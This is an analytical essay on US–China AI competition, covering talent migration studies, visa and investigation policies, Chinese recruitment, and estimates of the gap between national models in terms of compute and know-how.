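Between 1933 and 1941, German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers. Twenty-six of them later worked in the United States. To measure their influence, Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of American patents in which these émigrés were active with 106 classes in which only other German chemists were. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others, and it stayed higher into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

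Moser and colleagues made a second estimate because the émigrés might simply have moved into fields that were about to boom in America. It used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, whether or not they later reached the United States, since no one had chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. This estimate was higher, at 71%, perhaps because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the estimates dropped noticeably when Moser and colleagues allowed for earlier trends in each field.

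The émigrés took out only 157 American patents between 1920 and 1970, so most of the increase came from other people. These other inventors were Americans who entered the fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Americans who already worked in the fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors were especially active after 1940 and through the 1950s, and the co-inventors' own collaborators also patented more. Much of the gain therefore took seven years or more to appear.

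A larger migration helped American mathematics much less. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and developed their own specialities. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans who had worked in fields the Soviets favoured, such as differential equations, with those in fields the Soviets neglected, such as statistics.

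The newcomers averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about seven for the Americans. But an American whose earlier work overlapped fully with Soviet mathematics published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose work did not overlap at all. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. The loss was, if anything, larger in the 2000s than in the 1990s. The quarter of Americans most exposed to the competition also wrote roughly 12 to 20% fewer highly cited papers, depending on the measure. Those who wrote papers with an émigré did not have this decline, but they did not produce more highly cited work than before either.

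The émigrés' papers roughly offset the drop in the Americans' output, so Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much. The main reason seems to be that the number of jobs was nearly fixed. Harvard's president and the chairman of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, but all of them refused. Some Americans moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing.

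The number of migrants therefore predicts little about their effect. The 26 people in chemistry drew others into fields that had room to expand, while the 336 in mathematics entered a job market that could not absorb them. Frontier AI laboratories are growing fast, so AI resembles chemistry in that a foreign researcher who joins a laboratory need not take anyone's job. But a laboratory's chips are limited in the short run. If each experiment a newcomer runs delays a colleague's, AI will behave more like mathematics, and recruiting another hundred excellent people will add less than their records suggest.

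### Losing access to other people's work

A country can also lose access to knowledge without losing any people. The First World War split scientists into an Allied and a Central camp in 1914. Journals arrived late or not at all, and scientists from the two camps stopped meeting. After the war, Allied scientists kept German and Austrian colleagues out of international bodies and conferences until the mid-1920s. The loss was serious for both camps, because before the war Germans had won more than 40% of Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and scientists in Britain and France had won another 35%.

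Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, examined papers from 160 journals between 1900 and 1930. After World War I began, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Scientists probably did not know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism, because citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way.

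To measure the effect, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research at home. In the United States, biochemists had relied on foreign research and biologists on domestic research. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the top 1% of research hurt scientists at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the less productive half. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and coined fewer of the scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

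Iaria and colleagues tested whether the war had directly caused some of this. The results held when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons research, and when they allowed for separate trends in each field and camp. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died in greater numbers.

These results support the view that a small amount of the very best knowledge matters a great deal, and they suggest that a leader could slow its rivals by keeping that knowledge secret. But the rivals would have to depend on it as much as the American biochemists depended on German work, and recent evidence suggests that Chinese scientists do not depend on American research that heavily. According to the South China Morning Post, *Building a Wall Around Science* found that rising tension between the United States and China from 2016 to 2019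 led Chinese scientists to cite American research much less, but did not appear to reduce the average productivity of researchers in China. American scientists continued to cite Chinese research as before.

One explanation is that Chinese scientists had good alternatives at home by then. Another is that, unlike the Allied and Central scientists, they could still read any American paper they needed. An average could also hide losses among the best researchers, where Iaria and colleagues found the largest losses, so the Chinese result is reassuring only about ordinary science. Neither study covers a laboratory that never publishes its best methods.

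Chinese AI developers also publish more than American ones. Ending all research exchange now would deprive American laboratories of Chinese papers and add little protection for methods they already keep secret.

### Visa limits and investigations

In 2004 the annual US limit on H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for most employers. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used this change to study multinationals and found that companies dependent on skilled foreign workers employed more people at their foreign offices. In one group of companies, each refused visa led to 0.9 extra hires abroad. The jobs were at both new and existing offices, particularly in Canada, India and China.

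When a visa is refused, hiring the researcher abroad is a nearly complete substitute for the company, but the effect on the country depends on where the job goes. An American laboratory that employs a researcher in Toronto keeps that person's know-how within the firm and within a friendly country. If it employs the same person in Beijing, the researcher gains experience that a Chinese competitor can hire without anyone having to emigrate. Glennon's figures cover skilled workers in general, but a frontier laboratory that restricts access to its model weights may be less willing to spread its staff over several countries. Such a laboratory would lose the researcher altogether if the visa were refused.

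Investigations of scientists with links to China, by contrast, discouraged people who were already in the United States. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage in autumn 2018. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, began investigating scientists over undisclosed foreign ties. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that four years of work had turned up very little evidence of stolen trade secrets. Thorp opposed the programme and edits the *Science* journals, whose contributors include many of the scientists concerned.

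In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations by following more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. The productivity of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of scientists with collaborators in other foreign countries, especially when citations were taken into account. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a brief by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, adds that in the most affected fields both the United States and China published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did, which was a poor result if the purpose was to gain ground on China.

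In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked beyond medicine and matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had published only with colleagues from other countries. The groups were alike before 2019. Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese links received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the other group.

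Many of them also changed their research topics, which on average protected some of their funding. Changing topics did not help scientists of Asian descent, scientists early in their careers, or those in sensitive fields such as electronics. In the sensitive fields, it was associated with even larger losses.

The difference in funding is large, but the pandemic began only a year after the groups diverged, and China's closed borders must have hurt people with Chinese collaborators more than others. The figures on people who stopped publishing are also harder to interpret for AI. Li and colleagues counted anyone who went three years without a paper as having left, and found these departures concentrated in fields that included computing. A professor who moved to a secretive AI company would count as having left, even while contributing more to American AI than before.

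### The rules on movement in 2026

Several American and Chinese rules now affect AI researchers. President Trump's proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. It exempts undergraduates and has no end date. The Biden administration kept it, and in 2026 Infocom still listed these limits among the obstacles to movement. KrASIA reported that the second Trump administration has also begun to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government.

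In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 fee to new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the United States. Officials later explained that foreign students already in the country could change to an H-1B without paying, so the main route by which foreign researchers enter American AI is exempt. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, which appealed. Other groups and several states sued separately. Under the proclamation the fee was to lapse after twelve months unless the president extended it, so it still applies in October 2026 only if he did. The administration has also proposed higher wage requirements for these visas, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

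A $100,000 fee will hardly stop a frontier laboratory from hiring someone it badly wants, since in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was offering some AI researchers packages worth $100 million at Meta. Universities and young companies will find the fee much harder to pay. If the fee affects AI, it will probably concentrate foreign talent in the richest companies and leave less of it in the places where future specialists train.

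China has been making it easier for scientists to enter and harder for them to leave. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from an employer. The visa is too new for there to be much evidence of its effects, and China starts with very few foreign AI researchers, since nearly everyone doing AI research there also took their first degree there.

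Beijing has also adopted rules that let it stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years. According to Infocom, the rules apply to people who break export controls in ways that threaten China's industrial or technological security. But a researcher who cannot tell which conversations abroad might count as exporting technology has a reason to stay in China, and one who already lives abroad has a reason not to return.

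The Soviet Union is an extreme precedent for exit controls. It kept its mathematicians in the country for decades, and they built up skills that few Americans had. But about 9% of the 12,224 Soviet mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data emigrated once they could, and those who went to the United States had published more than twice as many papers before 1992 as those who remained. Exit controls can preserve a pool of talent while they last, but they also cut people off from foreign colleagues, and the most productive people are the most likely to leave when the controls end.

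### China's recruitment of researchers

China relies more on attracting talent than on controlling it. Mint reports that Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, flew to California when Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff. Some of his clients had authorised him to match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. Sun looks for people born in China who work at companies such as Google, Anthropic and Meta. Two of the best-known recruits to Chinese companies are Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google who now heads AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist.

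Local governments add their own money. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees, and Shanghai's Pudong district offers leading young scientists up to about $14.7 million in project funding. Companies also recruit in person. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all had stands at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego. One Chinese student at Princeton told KrASIA that Microsoft's staff in Beijing might have worse cloud services than its American staff, which would make a Chinese company the better choice. If so, American limits on computing in China make it easier for Chinese companies to hire.

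Since 2011, China's Young Thousand Talents programme has given Chinese scientists abroad money and posts to return. Shi, Liu and Wang evaluated it in *Science* in 2023, comparing returnees with similar Chinese scientists who stayed abroad. The programme attracted very good scientists, but generally not the very best. After returning, the recruits published more than their counterparts overseas, mainly papers on which they were senior author. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the gain to larger budgets and research teams.

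People chose whether to return, so this is weaker evidence than an expulsion or a visa lottery, although comparing returnees with closely matched scientists who did not return reduces the problem. It suggests that a government can get more output from strong scientists by giving them resources. The money may have appealed less to scientists who already had excellent laboratories abroad. Recent AI recruits such as Wu and Yao had senior or prominent positions in America, so Chinese companies may now be reaching people whom the government programme could not.

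### Where researchers want to live

In 2021 Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues published a survey of 524 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The United States was the most popular destination for those willing to move, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. The researchers most often cited professional opportunities as a reason, and just under half said a country's immigration policy was important. The survey predates ChatGPT, the $100,000 visa fee and the rise of DeepSeek, so its results are out of date, but they suggest that a country where people can do exciting work keeps some of its appeal even when its visa system is unpleasant.

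Newer surveys, which are not specific to AI, give mixed results. An official US census found that about four-fifths of the 6,700 Chinese citizens who earned research doctorates in the country between July 2023 and June 2024 intended to stay. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, 59% planned to return to China after graduating, up from 38% a year earlier. Mint reports both findings.

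The surveys may not conflict. The American census covers only graduates in the United States from before Trump's second term, whereas LinkedIn's survey covers students in many countries and probably attracted people who were already looking for jobs. A rise of 21 points in one year is large enough to take seriously, but it could partly reflect a change in who answered. Intentions also predict behaviour poorly. One doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around him stayed in America and 30% went back, which falls between the two surveys' results.

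The reasons to move have changed more clearly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but that in 2025 China also had many opportunities at the frontier. If professional opportunities still matter most to researchers, as they did in Zwetsloot's survey, the opportunities in China weaken America's attraction more than any single visa rule does.

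### Months instead of decades

The historical studies measure papers and patents over years or decades, but the argument about AGI concerns perhaps a few hundred specialists whose moves could matter within months. The studies show most clearly how a country gains or loses the ability to produce experts. Germany's departments declined as they hired weaker successors, and America's gain in chemistry grew as newcomers learned the émigrés' fields. If AGI is only two or three years away, these effects will barely have begun by the time it arrives, and what matters is the knowledge people already have when they move.

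Unlike labour, that knowledge can spread to a new laboratory without leaving the old one. When a researcher leaves an American laboratory for a Chinese one, the American laboratory loses a worker, but the researcher's former colleagues still know what they knew before, and the new colleagues soon learn some of it. A single move can therefore shrink a lead without making the leader less capable. Papers and patents cannot be used to measure this transfer, because both countries can read them wherever the author lives. Those who built the TEA laser learned how from visits and calls within months. That is closer to the time scale that matters here, but nobody has measured how long the same transfer takes between two AI laboratories.

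The small numbers in the claim are less of a problem than they seem. Twenty-six chemists were enough to change the direction of American invention, and the boycott after 1914 hurt the most productive scientists most. Both results fit the idea that a few people and a little knowledge at the frontier matter far more than the average. But they are estimates across many fields and scientists, so they don't reliably predict what happens when one head of research leaves.

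The German case counts against the idea that the leading teams will stay where they are. Germany had more Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry than any other country, and its own government drove out a large part of its scientific staff within a few years. No recent American policy has been nearly as severe. The American investigations and visa limits reduced funding, output and probably arrivals, but most established Chinese researchers stayed. A country can evidently subject its existing experts to many investigations and restrictions without losing most of them, but a lead that depends on where people choose to live will last only as long as governments let them choose.

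Meta's layoffs in 2026 might offer a better test for AI, because they put people on the market for reasons unrelated to the prospects of the Chinese companies that wanted to hire them. An economist could compare how quickly models improved at companies that hired from Meta and at similar companies that did not. Stronger companies would tend to attract better recruits, so the study would need records of who received offers as well as who accepted them. It would also need monthly measurements of the models, since these specialists no longer publish their best work.

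## How far apart national models are, and how much know-how explains

Frontier labs seldom publish their best methods, so a country's models are better evidence of what its labs know than its papers are. Several organisations compare American and Chinese models, and their estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to about eight months. Much of this variation arises because they measure different things.

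### Counts and scores

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. The count gives some idea of how many teams do original work, but a small specialised model counts as much as the best chatbot.

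Stanford HAI measures model quality mainly with Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI concludes from this 39-point (2.7%) difference that the gap between the two countries has effectively closed.

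The percentage means very little because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same two models would be 1.6% apart. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model's answer only about 56% of the time, excluding ties. OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's and 17 ahead of ByteDance's.

The 39-point gap put the Chinese model about five months behind. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. A lag of several months can produce only a small gap in scores because a few months of progress makes little difference to most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

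Companies can also game Arena's ratings. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can privately test variants of a model, and that training a model on Arena data raises its rating. In 2025 Meta faced criticism for tuning special versions of Llama 4 to climb the leaderboard, though it disputed some of this.

### Lags in months

Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best Chinese model with 145.3. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 8.7-point gap corresponds to about seven and a half months. However, the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from 140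 to 153, which is nearly a year of progress, so the three-year average is more reliable than the gap on any one date.

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, but behind the leading American models. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the new Chinese best, about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

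CAISI's method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On this scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

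The gap varies greatly from test to test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. When both models score this close to 100%, the gap in scores is small even if one model lags far behind. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

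On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked comparable to American models that were two months old. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. But CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments, so a check from outside the United States is useful.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a partial measure of the gap between national models by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the lag was six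 to ten months.

UK AISI warns that it has few such simulated networks and that its tests probably slightly understate what the open models can do. Its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is also based on older models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from November 2025 and February 2026, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. We can't infer from that lag how long the next Chinese models will take to match those two.

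Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, seems not to have matched the newest frontier models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below them at hacking. But of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the commentator scaling01 (2026). It also ranked third on an independent index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a model does so well on some tests and so much worse on others.

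A lag in months can also understate a gap in capability. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed ones on average, but 8 points behind on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. An open model may match the frontier of four months ago when the newest closed model is already far above it.

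| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, using Arena | March 2026 | Which answers people prefer | 39 points, or about five months |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | Seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models on the same index | Four months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields, some of them private | About eight months |
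| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models on hacking tasks | Four to seven months |

These comparisons include no models released after July 2026. Up to then, the lag had not grown, and on hacking it had shrunk, even though American laboratories were using AI for more of their research. This is some evidence against the idea that the leader's advantage is already growing, although a constant lag in time would still mean a widening gap in capability if progress is speeding up.

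### Competitive models from other countries

Few other countries have trained models that come close. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, and most of them must be from LG AI Research, which made four. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

France's Mistral AI had an Arena rating of 1,416 in March 2026, only 8 points below DeepSeek but 87 below the leader. At the recent rate of progress, the gap with the leader was nearly a year. Mistral Medium 3 was about as far behind in May 2025, when it scored 134.9 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. A European company can evidently build a good general model, but Mistral has been further behind the leader than the best Chinese companies have.

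The United Kingdom is harder to place. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Epoch lists Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the world at the end of 2025, as both American and British. Britain has some of the people who can build a frontier model, but they work for an American company and depend on its chips.

### Chips and money

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI. Each country's share is harder to determine. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but data centres differ enormously in size and many contain few AI chips.

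*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, provides a better estimate, based on a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. These shares, now more than a year old, are rough because the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025, owners have reasons to conceal some of their machines, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad.

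Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This probably exaggerates the difference in resources, because private investment leaves out government money and what large companies spend from their own revenue. The gap between large companies' spending plans is smaller. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, while four large American companies plan to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times as much.

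### One-fifth of the compute

A country with less computing power will trail even if its researchers know everything the leader's researchers know. Suppose that the training compute of the best models grows fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows fifteenfold. If a follower has one-fifth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, its lag is the time the leader takes to grow fivefold:

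lag = ln 5 / ln (5 × 3) ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the lag is slightly under six months. The difference in effective compute is still fivefold, but the lag is shorter because, with faster progress, the leader passed the follower's present level more recently. The formula also works for a difference in methods, since a follower whose methods are half as efficient has the same effective compute as one with half the chips.

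| Follower's position | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if efficiency grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the compute, equal methods | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| One-tenth of the compute, equal methods | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| One-fifth of the compute, methods half as efficient | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| One-fifth of the compute, methods twice as efficient | 4.1 months | 3.2 months |
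| Equal compute, methods half as efficient | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |

A ten-month lag could therefore mean that the follower has few chips, or that it has more chips but worse methods, and the lag alone isn't enough to tell which.

The growth rates are uncertain too. One estimate puts compute growth for notable models at 4.1-fold a year rather than fivefold. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from Gundlach's 2.1-fold to 2.5-fold at the frontier, through RAND's threefold, to Ho's tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Over most of this range, a follower with one-fifth of the compute trails by five to eight months. The example also assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the follower's compute only triples each year while the leader's grows fivefold, the lag rises from seven months to more than nine within a year.

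China's share of the supercomputers in Pilz's data is one-fifth of America's, and the predicted lag of seven months equals Epoch's average. The match is partly luck, because a country doesn't train a model on all its chips at once. But it shows that a difference in chips is enough to explain a lag of this size, without any difference in know-how.

### The same comparison, model by model

Epoch's estimates of training compute for individual models make China's know-how look even stronger. Epoch estimates that training took about 66 trillion trillion calculations for GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative, and 4.2 trillion trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. With one-sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods, Moonshot should have been about a year behind. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points less than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, which is about four months of progress.

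Two open-weight models with almost the same training compute came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking used about 4.8 trillion trillion calculations and scored 145.3, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about 4.9 trillion trillion and scored 139.6. A few months earlier, xAI's Grok 3 had used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 but scored slightly lower.

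These comparisons are not conclusive. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run and had no reason to put its best secrets into a model it was giving away. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from compute that someone else paid for, and one that tunes its models to public benchmarks will look more efficient than it is. Still, if Chinese laboratories were much worse at turning compute into capability, the results would probably show the opposite.

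### Looking for a secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure know-how across the whole industry. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression splits each model's performance into four parts:

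log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period effect captures methods that everyone has adopted by a given date. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company do better than others with the same compute at the same time. The remainder reflects how well a particular model turned out. Because compute is in the same equation, Mertens and colleagues can express each of the other effects as a multiple of compute. Using ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so a developer effect of 0.789 is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

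DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft and Nvidia each got about 60 times as much. But models from the same company differ almost as widely. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so having the right company's recipe evidently doesn't guarantee an efficient model.

Mertens and colleagues do not compare countries, but their coefficients allow it. The coefficients imply multipliers of about 23 for the Chinese start-up 01.AI, 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 7 for Alibaba, 6 for Google and 5 for Meta. No national pattern is visible. Alibaba is ahead of Google and Meta, and 01.AI is ahead of every American company except Microsoft and Nvidia.

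The American leaders do better when the comparison is limited to the 61 largest models from major developers. In this sample, OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about four times DeepSeek's, which would be worth about six months at the growth rates in the worked example, or nearly the whole lag. But OpenAI's estimated efficiency is also 24 times Alibaba's in this sample, compared with only 1.5 times in the full sample. The estimates vary too much with the choice of models to establish or rule out an American lead in know-how.

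Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to chips. Their figure probably overstates the role of compute, because their "frontier" runs from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 was well below the real frontier when Meta released it, since the stronger GPT-4 was already out. Their estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is about eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. As a result, compute at their frontier grows 5,000-fold in under two years, when the usual trend would give less than a twentyfold increase.

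Correcting one of these problems does not overturn the conclusion. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, then by Mertens and colleagues' coefficient, compute explains about 90% of the improvement between the two models, down from more than 100% in the original estimate. Starting from GPT-4 would shrink both the improvement to be explained and the growth in compute. When they repeated the analysis without their least reliable compute estimates, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

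A more serious limitation is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Excluding these models leaves out the method behind much of the recent progress. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

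### Where the efficiency came from

Another way to judge how much secret know-how matters is to ask which methods made AI more efficient and whether they were secret. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations.

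Most innovations had small effects. Changes to the optimiser, the activation functions and other components each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of all the tested changes, including the move to Google's Transformer design, gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one without them.

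The Transformer was an exception because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a gap of 352 times. The value of DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Smaller changes bring the total efficiency gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

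The researchers extrapolate very far, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. The result is also sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. They did not test training data themselves, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Even so, the result matters for national know-how because the two largest innovations were public. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. Most of the measured gain in efficiency until 2023 therefore came from knowledge available to laboratories in any country, though only those with enough chips could take full advantage of it. Frontier laboratories have become much more secretive since then, so the gains of the last three years may have spread less freely.

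The result also makes it harder to separate compute from know-how, because a country with too few chips to benefit fully from large-scale methods looks less efficient even when its researchers fully understand them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another possible explanation of the pattern: researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, researchers who expect to have few chips could look for methods that work well at small scale. Chinese laboratories have had a strong reason to do that since 2022.

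### How fast followers catch up

Efficiency also determines how long a follower that cannot get more chips would need to reach the leader's present level. If export controls froze the follower's compute at one-fifth of what the leader uses today, it would have to make its methods five times as efficient. How long that takes depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency progress is right.

| Growth in efficiency | Basis | Time to reach the leader's present level |
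|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Gundlach's estimate for small models | About four years |
| 2.1-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues, at the frontier | 26 months |
| Threefold a year | RAND | 18 months |
| About sevenfold a year | Mertens and colleagues, smallest models to reach a fixed score | 10 months |

The sevenfold figure comes from data in Mertens and colleagues, where the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a decade of progress added up to less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

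Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly at better training algorithms, whereas Mertens and colleagues counted anything that raises a score, including better data and help from a larger model. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, a small model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one and training it to imitate the original. Microsoft trained its efficient Phi models partly on text written by larger models. The count excludes the compute used for those larger models. Followers can apparently catch up very fast when they have a stronger model to learn from, but much more slowly when they have to improve the basic methods themselves.

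The estimate of shared progress also varies with the period and the developers included. Mertens and colleagues found that methods available to everyone improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the full period, but according to their coefficients, all of this gain had arrived by mid-2024. Among the ten major developers alone, shared progress was only about twofold, which was not statistically distinguishable from no progress. A follower that relies on methods spreading through the industry could therefore wait a long time between gains.

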